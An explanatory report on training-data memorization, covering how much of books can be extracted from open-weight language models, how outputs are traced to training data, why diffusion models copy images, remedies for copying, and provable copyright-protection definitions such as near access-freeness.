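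A match alone also can't establish which source caused it. If a model reproduces an intricate photograph almost pixel for pixel, that is strong evidence that it trained on that image. But most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, and the output looks the same whichever website's copy the model learned from.

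## How much training text can be recovered from language models

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* searched 175 million images generated by Stable Diffusion for copies of its training images. Measuring copying in a language model takes much less computation, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with the weights can multiply the probabilities of a passage's tokens to get the chance that the model will reproduce it, without generating any text.

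### The chance of an exact continuation

An older test for memorization gives only a yes or no answer. Researchers split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, then give the model the prefix and check whether greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, reproduces the suffix exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this test can miss a memorized passage. Pythia 12B, an open model, got the first 36 tokens of one suffix right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding picked the wrong token and the text diverged from the original. If it had picked the correct one, every later token would have been correct too. With random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole suffix.

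Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability $p$ of the exact suffix. If its tokens are $y_1$ to $y_{50}$, then

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The program runs the original passage through the model once and records the probability of each correct token. Even a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance will reproduce all 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$.

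The chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one exact copy is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To make that chance at least $q$, someone needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. If $p$ is 0.01 and $q$ is 0.5, the fraction comes to 68.97, so 69 attempts give about even odds. A 95% chance takes 299. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed with it.

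A low probability of reproducing training text matters more when the person prompting the model can check the outputs, or when many people enter the same prompt. A thief can test each candidate credit card number, but someone trying to recover a page of an unfamiliar novel can't tell which of a thousand versions is the real one. If a million users each enter the same prefix and $p$ is 0.1%, about a thousand of them will receive the exact passage.

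### Two hundred books, fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculated these probabilities for 200 books in 14 models. The books came from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers drew 100 books at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta.

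They began a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and they counted the suffix as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average (geometric mean). A book's coverage is the share of its characters within at least one extracted suffix.

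The table gives the coverage of six books in five of the models. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights. Phi 4 has 14 billion.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 58.2% | 1.7% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 1.9% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
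| *Ulysses* | 0.1% | 1.6% | 76.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.7% | 11.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| *Beloved* | 0.1% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Larger models generally memorize more, but size can't explain the results for *Ulysses*, where coverage differs almost fiftyfold between Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B. The two models are almost the same size, come from the same company and were both trained on Books3, so something else about the training must have changed.

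Phi 4's developers say they didn't train it on whole copyrighted books. It can still reproduce a few passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but the book quotes these passages from other sources, such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction can therefore show that a model was trained on certain words without showing which book or website they came from.

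High coverage doesn't mean that someone could extract a whole book in one go, because the test supplies 50 tokens of the real text before every suffix. Rebuilding a book this way would require about half of it to begin with. Cooper and colleagues tried to recover the first Harry Potter book without that help. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the book's opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and used beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The program fed the model's output back to it, 50 tokens at a time. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter number.

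The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Haviv and colleagues' objection that the prompt often supplies part of the recovered work barely applies here. But the researchers who ran the test describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books in it.

### What the average hides

Cooper and colleagues sampled passages at random from across Books3 and could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B, the highest rate of any model in that test. This average doesn't show how memorization is distributed among the books. With 1,000 equally long books, a model would average 0.6% if it had memorized six of them completely and nothing else, or if it had memorized 0.6% of every book. The distinction matters in copyright cases, where defendants cite low averages like this to argue that memorization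 is a rare bug.

The results for individual books are much closer to the first case. In Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for 126 of the 200 books, and the covered text was often mostly the copyright notice. Coverage was above 10% for 41 books, above 50% for 15 and above 90% for only three: the first two Harry Potter books and John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The researchers picked half of the books by hand, and many of those were famous, so the proportions with high coverage are probably larger than they would be for Books3 as a whole.

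Coverage can differ widely even among one author's books, so an average over all books, or over one author's, is a poor estimate for a particular title. The same model's coverage is 14.3% for Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% for his novel *The Water Dancer*, and zero for his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*.

Short prompts can also cause low coverage. When the researchers lengthened the prefix from 50 tokens to 800, coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. Longer prefixes made much less difference for some other books.

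*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers also recovered long passages of books from some commercial models, though not in every attempt. Probabilities are harder to calculate for commercial models because outsiders don't have the weights. The detailed figures for books come mainly from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, so they may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

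### Telling memorization from a good guess

A model may also continue a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. To see how often this happens, Cooper and colleagues ran their test on books published in 2025, after the models' training ended. In one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no suffix had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The 0.1% threshold is far above that, so it almost certainly excludes a lot of memorized text.

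In the follow-up *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) chose a separate threshold for each book. They paired *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 could not have trained on. After they removed quotations from older works, no passage in the newer book had a probability above about $10^{-21}$. They counted every passage in *The Da Vinci Code* above that level as memorized, which came to 68.5% of the book, compared with 10.1% at the 0.1% threshold.

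Most of this text would never appear in practice. For a 95% chance of extracting a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$, someone would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of the book that someone could expect to extract word for word falls to 12.3%. This smaller figure may matter more in court, since Lemley and Cooper expect US law to treat a model as containing a copy only if the work is easy to extract.

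The larger figure is less certain because it depends on the most predictable passage in a single comparison book and comes with no error rate. But it doesn't depend on borderline cases alone, since 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times stricter.

Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorization than long ones. The same study tested OLMo 2 32B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. The researchers used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With greedy decoding, the model produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. It can't have memorized the newer passages, which suggests that about a quarter of its matches on the training text were also guesses. A study that tested only training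 text would have counted those guesses as memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and one newer passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

Results from unusual prompts also need to be checked against text the model could not have trained on. An earlier method searched for a short prompt that made a model produce a chosen quotation, and treated success as evidence of memorization. It worked on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues found that it worked equally well with a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

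### Searching the training data for matching words

Extraction tests whether a model can reproduce a known text, while tracing by exact match takes a model's output and searches the training data for the same words. Tracing requires access to all of the training data, which few developers publish. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

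The search is fast because the tool has already sorted the training text alphabetically from every possible starting point. If the training text were just "the cat sat on the mat", the last two entries in the sorted list would be "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". If a model writes "the cat slept", the tool finds where that phrase would go in the list, which is between those two entries. The longest match must be with one of these neighbours, so the tool compares the phrase with both and finds "the cat".

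OLMoTrace repeats this from every position in the answer. It discards matches that run past the end of a sentence or sit inside longer matches, then keeps those with the rarest combinations of words. It keeps 23 matches for a 450-token answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation.

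In one example, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of hobbit fan fiction. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, the fan fiction is a supporting source, but the match doesn't show that it was a contributing one. Many other training documents probably contain such a common phrase, so a model trained without this one would very likely still produce it. Stories that never use the phrase may have contributed more, by teaching the model that hobbits go on adventures.

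A matching document may not support what the answer claims. If an answer says that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool can find pages containing those words, but one of them might be quoting the claim to correct it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

A long, distinctive match is stronger evidence of copying. If 50 tokens of an answer appear in only one training document, the Wikipedia results suggest coincidence is unlikely. But in a system with retrieval, the model may have copied the words from a retrieved document.

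Exact matching also misses sources when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first.

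## What makes a diffusion model memorize

Counting copies doesn't explain why a model memorizes some training pictures and not others. To find the causes, researchers have trained small diffusion models under controlled conditions and examined what happens inside Stable Diffusion as it reproduces a picture. They must account for the fact that a diffusion model that minimized its training loss exactly could produce only its training pictures.

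### The perfect denoiser only copies

Guessing the noise in a mixture amounts to guessing the picture underneath. For a fixed set of training pictures $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, a formula gives the guess with the lowest possible average error. It is a weighted average of the training pictures:

$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, z_j $$

The patch-comparison method described earlier uses these same weights $w_j$. Each weight shrinks exponentially with the training picture's squared distance from the noisy image, divided by $2(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. At high noise, many pictures share the weight and their average is a blur. As the noise falls, $1-\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks and small differences in distance produce large differences in weight. In the earlier example, two candidates at squared distances of 1 and 3 got 88% and 12% of the weight when $1-\bar\alpha_t$ was 0.5. If it falls to 0.1 and the distances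 stay the same, the nearer candidate gets 99.995%. Every later step then pulls the image towards that one training picture.

A large enough training set would prevent memorization, but the size required grows exponentially with the number of values in each picture. Even a 32-by-32 greyscale picture has 1,024 values, so no real collection is nearly large enough. Yet the face models that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained needed at most 100,000 training photographs to stop reproducing them.

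Real networks must therefore depart from the exact formula in a useful way. Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) argue in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* that networks smooth the formula. Halfway between two training pictures, a tiny change in the input can switch the formula's guess from one picture to the other. A network tends to learn a smoother function, in which several nearby training pictures influence the guess. This fits an older experiment in which researchers added noise to two training pictures, mixed them and denoised the mixture, producing a new picture somewhere between the two.

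Zhou and colleagues also propose smoothing the weights during training by dividing the exponents by a number called the temperature. In the example above, a temperature of 10 would change the split from 99.995% and 0.005% to 73% and 27%. If the temperature is too high, distant pictures blend in and the result stops looking like a real image.

### Training time and dataset size

A network's smoothness depends on how long it trains. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 million weights on 128 to 32,768 celebrity portraits from CelebA, converted to greyscale at 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and measured their quality and the share that were copies. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training portrait was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

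Quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, however many portraits there were. Copying took off later, after roughly 300 steps per training portrait, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 portraits and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points in training, the model made good new faces and no copies. These figures imply that with fewer than about 330 portraits, copying begins before the faces look good.

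Repetition alone can't explain why models trained on larger sets start memorizing later. It could account for the portrait results, because each step used 512 portraits, so 300 steps per portrait means that the network trained on each one about 150,000 times before it started copying, whatever the size of the set. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on the whole set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every model had trained on each of its pictures equally often. Larger sets still delayed memorization in proportion to their size.

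They explain the delay by splitting the perfect answer into a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular portraits. Neural networks generally learn smooth functions first. In a simplified network that the researchers could solve exactly, the error in each part shrinks over training time $\tau$ like $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, so a part with a hundredth of the rate $\lambda$ takes 100 times as long to learn. The rates fall into two separate groups, and the slower group, which produces memorization, gets slower as the training set grows.

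Doubling the network's width, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, halved both the training time needed to generate good pictures and the time before the network began copying training images. The simplified network never memorizes, no matter how long it trains, if there are more training examples than it has the capacity to fit.

### Duplicates and captions

*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) lists earlier experiments on other training conditions, in which copying increased with duplicated images, text prompts, guidance and larger models, and decreased with higher learning rates. Yu and colleagues cite a similar result, that LoRA add-ons with more adjustable weights memorized more.

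The formula for the perfect denoiser suggests why duplicates matter. If a photograph appears 50 times in the training set, it contributes 50 equal terms to the sum, so it gets 50 times the weight of a photograph at the same distance that appears once. The network also trains on it 50 times as often.

A caption works by narrowing the choice. In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim and colleagues describe this with a probability. Let $p$ be the probability of a particular training picture before the model examines the noisy image, and let $e^{\lambda}$ be how many times better that image fits this picture than the others on average. An ideal model then gives the picture the probability

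$$\pi = \frac{p\,e^{\lambda}}{p\,e^{\lambda} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose the training set has a million pictures and the noisy image fits one of them 1,000 times better than each of the others. Without a caption, $p$ is one in a million and $\pi$ is only 0.1%. If the caption "Storm light, Pell Point" belongs to just two pictures, $p$ is one half and the same fit makes $\pi$ 99.9%. A caption shared by thousands of pictures, such as "lighthouse", would leave many more candidates.

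### Isolated pictures or typical ones?

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about which pictures a model memorizes. Merger and Goldt found that isolated pictures are most at risk, while *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues) found that models reproduce typical ones first.

Merger and Goldt trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They measured each training picture's isolation as its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Then they matched each generated image to its closest training picture and calculated, for each training picture, the share of its matches that were copies. This share was higher for more isolated pictures. As the training set grew, copying declined and the link with isolation weakened.

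Their theory starts from the expected number of training pictures near a given point. If a randomly drawn picture has probability $p_{\text{in}}$ of landing within a set distance of the point, then the expected number among $P$ training pictures is $P\,p_{\text{in}}$. With a million training pictures and a probability of one in 100,000, the model would have about ten neighbours to blend. With a probability of one in ten million, there would usually be none, and if a single training picture did land there, the model would have nothing to blend it with. The theory predicts an abrupt switch from blending to copying, but the change was gradual in the experiments.

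It also correctly predicted which kinds of picture models would copy more. Models copied pictures of trucks and cars more than pictures of ships and aeroplanes, which are more alike, probably because of their blue backgrounds. They also copied portraits with hats more than portraits without hats, which are less varied.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues began with artificial data, because typicality is hard to measure in photographs. They generated strings of 16 symbols using rules that expand one symbol into two, then each of those into two, and so on. They made some rules much more common than others, which gave every string a known probability. They trained a model on 20,000 different strings out of more than 6 billion possible ones. At each checkpoint, they generated 100,000 strings and noted which training strings had appeared for the first time. On average, training strings built by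 common rules appeared earlier. Duplicates can't explain this, because no string was repeated in the training data.

They then trained a model on 10,000 CelebA portraits. Each portrait has labels for 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", which the researchers used to estimate how typical it was. Again, the model reproduced typical portraits earlier in training.

These results can both be true because the studies measured different things. Suppose 1,000 generated faces land nearest to a typical portrait and 1% of them are copies, while five land nearest to an unusual portrait and three of those are copies. By Merger and Goldt's measure, the copying rate is 60% for the unusual portrait and 1% for the typical one. But the model has produced ten copies of the typical portrait and only three of the unusual one, so someone searching for any copy would probably find one of the typical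 portrait first.

The studies also define "unusual" differently, one by the pixel distance between images and the other by the frequency of features. A portrait of a woman with brown hair and a slight smile has common features, but a strange backdrop could put it far from every other portrait in pixel distance.

Part of Merger and Goldt's result may come from how they define a copy. They compare an image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training pictures, usually with the same one-third rule as Bonnaire and colleagues. An image at distance 2 from its source counts as a copy if the next training picture is 10 away, but not if it is 5 away. The rule therefore makes imperfect copies of isolated pictures easier to detect. Merger and Goldt checked for this by running the same comparison on real photographs that the model hadn't trained on, and found almost no effect of isolation.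 That helps, but the bias would appear among near-copies of training pictures, and few of those photographs are near-copies. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also used the one-third rule, for portraits. The bias would work against their finding, which makes the finding more convincing.

Findings on how variety in the training data affects memorization are in some tension. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models took longer to memorize datasets with more rare features, whereas Merger and Goldt found more copying in more varied classes. But the first result compares separate models as they train, and the second compares classes within one finished model. A model may take longer to start reproducing a photographer's unusual picture, but an output that closely resembles her picture is more likely to be a copy.

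### Partial copying comes first

The artificial strings also allowed Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues to detect copied parts. A generated part may match a training string by chance, so they corrected for this. If the training set contains a fraction $f$ of all valid parts of some kind, and a fraction $m$ of the generated parts match it, the estimated share of copying is

$$\lambda = \frac{m-f}{1-f}$$

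For example, if the training set covers 40% of the valid parts and 70% of the generated parts match, $\lambda$ is 0.5. $\lambda$ rose before the model reproduced any complete string. At about the time full copying began, the model also started to overuse common parts and neglect rare ones, which the researchers call "slop". The portrait model went through a similar phase, in which faces became more generic before many of them were copies. A smaller portrait model began copying later but stayed in this phase longer.

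A test for whole copies alone would miss this phase. The measure deliberately counts all overproduction of training material as copying, but overusing common features doesn't prove that a model copied any particular picture.

### How a memorized picture emerges from noise

In Kim and colleagues' account, outlined earlier, a memorized caption brings the model's first estimate $\hat{x}_c$ close to the training picture $x^*$. Without the prompt, its estimate $\hat{x}_\emptyset$ is close to the average $\mu$ of all training pictures, so guidance by a factor $g$ gives roughly

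$$\mu + g\,(x^* - \mu)$$

Stable Diffusion is often run with $g = 7.5$. If some value in the image is 0.5 on average and 0.6 in the training picture, the guided estimate is 1.25. This is far above 0.6, but the program moves only part of the way toward it at each step.

The partly denoised image then becomes the input for both estimates. It now contains traces of the training picture, so even the estimate made without the prompt begins to move towards that picture. Guidance has less and less difference to exaggerate. At the last step, the error in the result is

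$$x_0 - x^* = (\hat{x}_c - x^*) + (g-1)(\hat{x}_c - \hat{x}_\emptyset)$$

If both estimates have reached the training picture, both terms vanish and the output is a copy.

Kim and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by generating 20 images for each of 446 training captions that Webster had collected. For 135 captions, at least one image had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the training picture. The first estimates for these captions were closer to the training picture than those for the other 311. The gap between the estimates with and without the prompt peaked early and then narrowed, as the theory suggests. A narrow gap doesn't prove copying, because the two estimates can also agree on something other than the training picture.

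The proofs assume that the model's guesses are the best possible on average, which real networks only approximate. But the account explains several signs of memorization that other researchers had found by experiment. For example, overshooting through guidance would explain why, as Huang and colleagues noticed, memorized prompts make Stable Diffusion take abnormally large denoising steps, sometimes large enough to leave the finished image visibly broken.

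### A warning sign during training

To check whether a model has started to memorize, developers normally have to pause training, generate thousands of images and compare them with the training set. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu et al., 2026) tests a quicker method, which measures how sharply the loss curves when the image changes slightly and the model's weights stay fixed. The Hessian in influence functions instead describes how the loss curves as the weights change.

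They compared the average curvature for training pictures with the average for held-out pictures. In models trained on CelebA portraits, the two stayed together at first and separated at about the point where copying accelerated. The researchers suggest stopping when the relative gap

$$\frac{\lvert C_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{held-out}}\rvert}{C_{\text{train}}}$$

exceeds a chosen limit. If the two curvatures are 100 and 70, the gap is 0.3. Waiting for the gap to peak would be too late, since by then copying was already high.

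A rising loss on held-out examples is the usual warning sign of memorization in machine learning. Bonnaire and colleagues saw that loss rise before copying began, but in Sule and colleagues' ImageNet models it kept falling even as copying reached 100%. The results may differ because Bonnaire and colleagues measured the loss at one very low noise level, where memorization matters most, while Sule and colleagues define it as an average over noise levels. A developer who relies on the average loss could therefore miss the onset of copying.

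In a heavily memorizing model, a training picture's curvature didn't predict how often the model reproduced it. Sule and colleagues tested only two datasets. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) proposes another check on the whole model, which can also be added to the training loss to reduce memorization.

### Remedies and their costs

Stopping training early is the remedy with the fewest drawbacks in the small experiments. In Bonnaire and colleagues' models, quality reached its best before copying began, so stopping between those two points didn't reduce it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues agree that early stopping can work, but warn that a developer who saves checkpoints too rarely may overshoot into the phase when the model produces generic pictures.

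Removing duplicates requires access to the training data. Deduplication nearly eliminated exact copies but not template copies in Webster's comparison of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. The experiments on unique strings also show that a model can memorize examples that appear only once.

Yu and colleagues compared several remedies for memorization on LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The copying score is the SSCD similarity between outputs and training images, so lower is better. Prompt fit is a CLIP score for how well an image matches its prompt, so higher is better.

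| Remedy | Copying, Pokémon | Prompt fit, Pokémon | Copying, portraits | Prompt fit, portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 33.20 | 0.93 | 29.54 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.65 | 33.26 | 0.53 | 29.49 |
| Training with differential privacy | 0.60 | 32.00 | 0.62 | 28.90 |
| Adding random words to the prompt | 0.72 | 32.22 | 0.74 | 29.11 |
| Optimising the prompt | 0.66 | 31.50 | 0.68 | 28.85 |
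| Changing the guidance | 0.79 | 33.24 | 0.71 | 29.65 |
| Steering away from training pictures | 0.50 | 33.05 | 0.40 | 29.72 |
| Filtering the LoRA's weights | 0.57 | 33.40 | 0.52 | 31.45 |

Removing duplicates barely affected how well images fit their prompts. Differential privacy, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, made the fit worse. Changing the guidance helped with portraits but slightly increased copying of Pokémon pictures. Steering away from training pictures worked best, but it relies partly on searching the training set during generation, and someone who downloads a LoRA usually doesn't have that set.

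Yu and colleagues developed the last method for such users. It splits the LoRA's changes into separate directions and compares each with the main directions in the original model's weights. Each direction has an input side and an output side, and its score is

$$a = \cos^2\theta_{\text{in}} \times \cos^2\theta_{\text{out}}$$

where the angles measure how far it departs from the original model's main directions. With both angles at 30 degrees the score is 0.56, and with both at 60 degrees it is 0.06. The filter weakens directions with low scores. In a test with deliberately repeated pictures, keeping only the high-scoring directions brought copying down to the level of the original model. Keeping only the low-scoring ones preserved the copying and made the pictures worse.

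Varying the captions during training also reduces copying, according to Huang and colleagues, but developers would have to retrain or fine-tune the model. Adding random words to a finished model's prompt is much easier but reduces copying much less. In the table, it barely reduced copying of Pokémon pictures.

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, also found that it often added unrequested objects. Optimising the prompt and changing the guidance had the same problem, while methods that adjust the starting noise tended to blur the image.

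Lian and colleagues' method acts on attention heads, the parts of the network through which the prompt's words affect the image. With memorized prompts, a few heads in the first four layers that contain them respond unusually strongly. Weakening the three strongest heads in each layer greatly reduced copying, while weakening the three weakest had almost no effect. The method removes the part of the strongest heads' response that comes from the prompt.

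On 500 memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method lowered the average copying score from 0.51 to 0.16. Prompt fit, multiplied by 100, fell from 30.1 to 25.9. Treating all 16 layers lowered copying to 0.07 but prompt fit to 17.4, so many images presumably no longer showed what the user asked for. Some loss of fit may be unavoidable, since a training photograph usually matches its own caption well. The method took 1,115 seconds for 500 samples, while six other methods took between 1,090 and 5,420 seconds.

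Huang and colleagues instead limit the size of the denoising steps. They learn the normal range of step sizes from about 50 ordinary generations and correct an image only when its step size leaves that range. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the measured copying rate to 0.0% and added about 0.01 seconds per image.

Removing duplicates has held up best, within its limits, because it worked both in a full-sized model and in Yu and colleagues' later comparison. Changing prompts has held up worst. Attention heads, step limits and weight filtering look promising, but the evidence comes from their inventors' own tests. Except for weight filtering, the methods applied during generation leave the memorized picture in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch those methods off.

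### From small face datasets to billions of images

Bonnaire and colleagues' largest training set had 32,768 portraits, and their largest model had 16 million weights. They mostly used a simpler training algorithm than commercial developers do. When they used the more common one, Adam, on artificial data, they still found the two separate times, but both came after far fewer steps. The figure of 300 steps per picture is therefore specific to their set-up, while the growing delay is more likely to be general.

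Stable Diffusion's training set had at least two billion pictures. At 300 steps per picture, memorization would begin after 600 billion steps, or about 1,900 years at ten steps a second. This extrapolates too far for the figure to be reliable, but it suggests that a model on this scale won't memorize its training set as a whole. Stable Diffusion does reproduce some pictures, so something special about those pictures must explain why.

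In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues found that most of the pictures they recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in its training set. The small experiments mostly leave duplicates out, and Merger and Goldt's measure of isolation would give the wrong answer for duplicated pictures. A hundred copies of a photograph are one another's nearest neighbours, so the photograph looks well surrounded even though the model has only one picture to learn from. Merger and Goldt's theory also assumes that examples are drawn independently, which isn't true of a web collection full of reposted product photographs.

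The small face models also work without captions and directly on pixels. Stable Diffusion works on compressed versions of images, which may be close together even when the original photographs are far apart in pixels. Merger and Goldt accept that the relevant distance may depend on the network. They also suggest that a prompt makes the data sparser, since only pictures with similar captions remain as neighbours. If so, a photograph's caption can isolate it among two billion others, although their experiments didn't test this.

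A big model's developer may also stop training while the model is still getting better at combining ideas. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether partial copying can already occur at that stage. Large models provide a little evidence that a picture can be at risk of being copied even without duplicates. Imagen reproduced three unusual pictures that each appeared only once in its training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none in a similar test, but the models differed in size, training data and much else, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

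## Proven limits on how much of a work can reach an output

The remedies for memorization described so far have been tested, but none is guaranteed to work. A method that prevents copying on 500 known prompts may fail on one that nobody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every prompt, provided its assumptions hold. The proofs in this area compare a model with one trained without a particular work, and establish an upper limit on how much more likely the first model is to produce any given output.

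### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a definition around access to the original, which US law requires for copying alongside substantial similarity. For each copyrighted work $C$ in the training data, the developer names a "safe" model that trained without $C$. The developer's actual model $p$ is $k$-near access-free, or $k$-NAF, if for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

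$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^k\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

The number $k$ is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio.

Many different outputs could count as copies of $C$. Let $E$ be the set of all of them. Adding up the inequality over every output in $E$ gives

$$p(E \mid x) = \sum_{y \in E} p(y \mid x) \le 2^k \sum_{y \in E} \mathrm{safe}_C(y \mid x) = 2^k\,\mathrm{safe}_C(E \mid x)$$

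This works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to turn the legal test of substantial similarity into a formula.

With $k = 10$, the multiplier is 1,024. If the safe model has a one in a billion chance of producing a copy, the actual model's chance is at most about one in a million. But if the safe model's chance is one in a thousand, the limit is 1.024, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

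The guarantee therefore depends on the safe model being very unlikely to copy by accident. Vyas and colleagues expect this for most works, because the chance of reproducing a text by luck falls exponentially with its length. An exception is a prompt that contains the work and asks the model to print it. The safe model would then copy it, so the definition allows the actual model to do the same. They consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

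They also define a weaker version, which limits the average of $\log_2(p/\mathrm{safe}_C)$ over the model's outputs instead of its largest value. A model can meet this limit and still occasionally copy a work. Suppose the safe model has a $2^{-100}$ chance of producing a certain paragraph, while the actual model produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the safe one. The copy adds 0.01 × (100 − 6.6), or about 0.93 bits, to the average, and the other outputs slightly reduce it, so the model meets an average limit of 1 bit.

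### Splitting the data in two

Training a separate safe model for each of a million works would take a million training runs. Vyas and colleagues need only two. They split the training data into halves and train one model on each, $q_1$ and $q_2$. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. They then combine the two by taking the smaller probability for each output:

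$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the total of the smaller values, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that only the first half contains the lighthouse photograph, and that $q_1$ has memorized it.

| Output | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the photograph | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
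| New picture A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| New picture B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The copy disappears because $q_2$ never produces it. The smaller value is never above $q_1$ or $q_2$, so the combined probability is at most $1/Z$ times either one. That gives

$$k \le \log_2 \frac{1}{Z} = \log_2 \frac{1}{0.6} \approx 0.74$$

Picture A reaches this limit, since 0.5 is 1.67 times 0.3 and $2^{0.74}$ is 1.67.

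$Z$ measures how closely the two models agree. If they had no outputs in common, $Z$ would be zero and there would be no combined model. Large training sets help the models agree, as they did with Kadkhodaie and colleagues' two face models.

The construction fails when copies of the same work are in both halves of the training data. If someone has reposted the lighthouse photograph and the second half contains the repost, $q_2$ may also give the copy a probability of 0.4 and each new picture 0.3. The smaller values are then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so $Z$ is 1 and $k$ is 0, the best possible score, even though the combined model copies the photograph 40% of the time. The inequality still holds, but $q_2$ is no longer a safe model because it was trained on a copy of the photograph.

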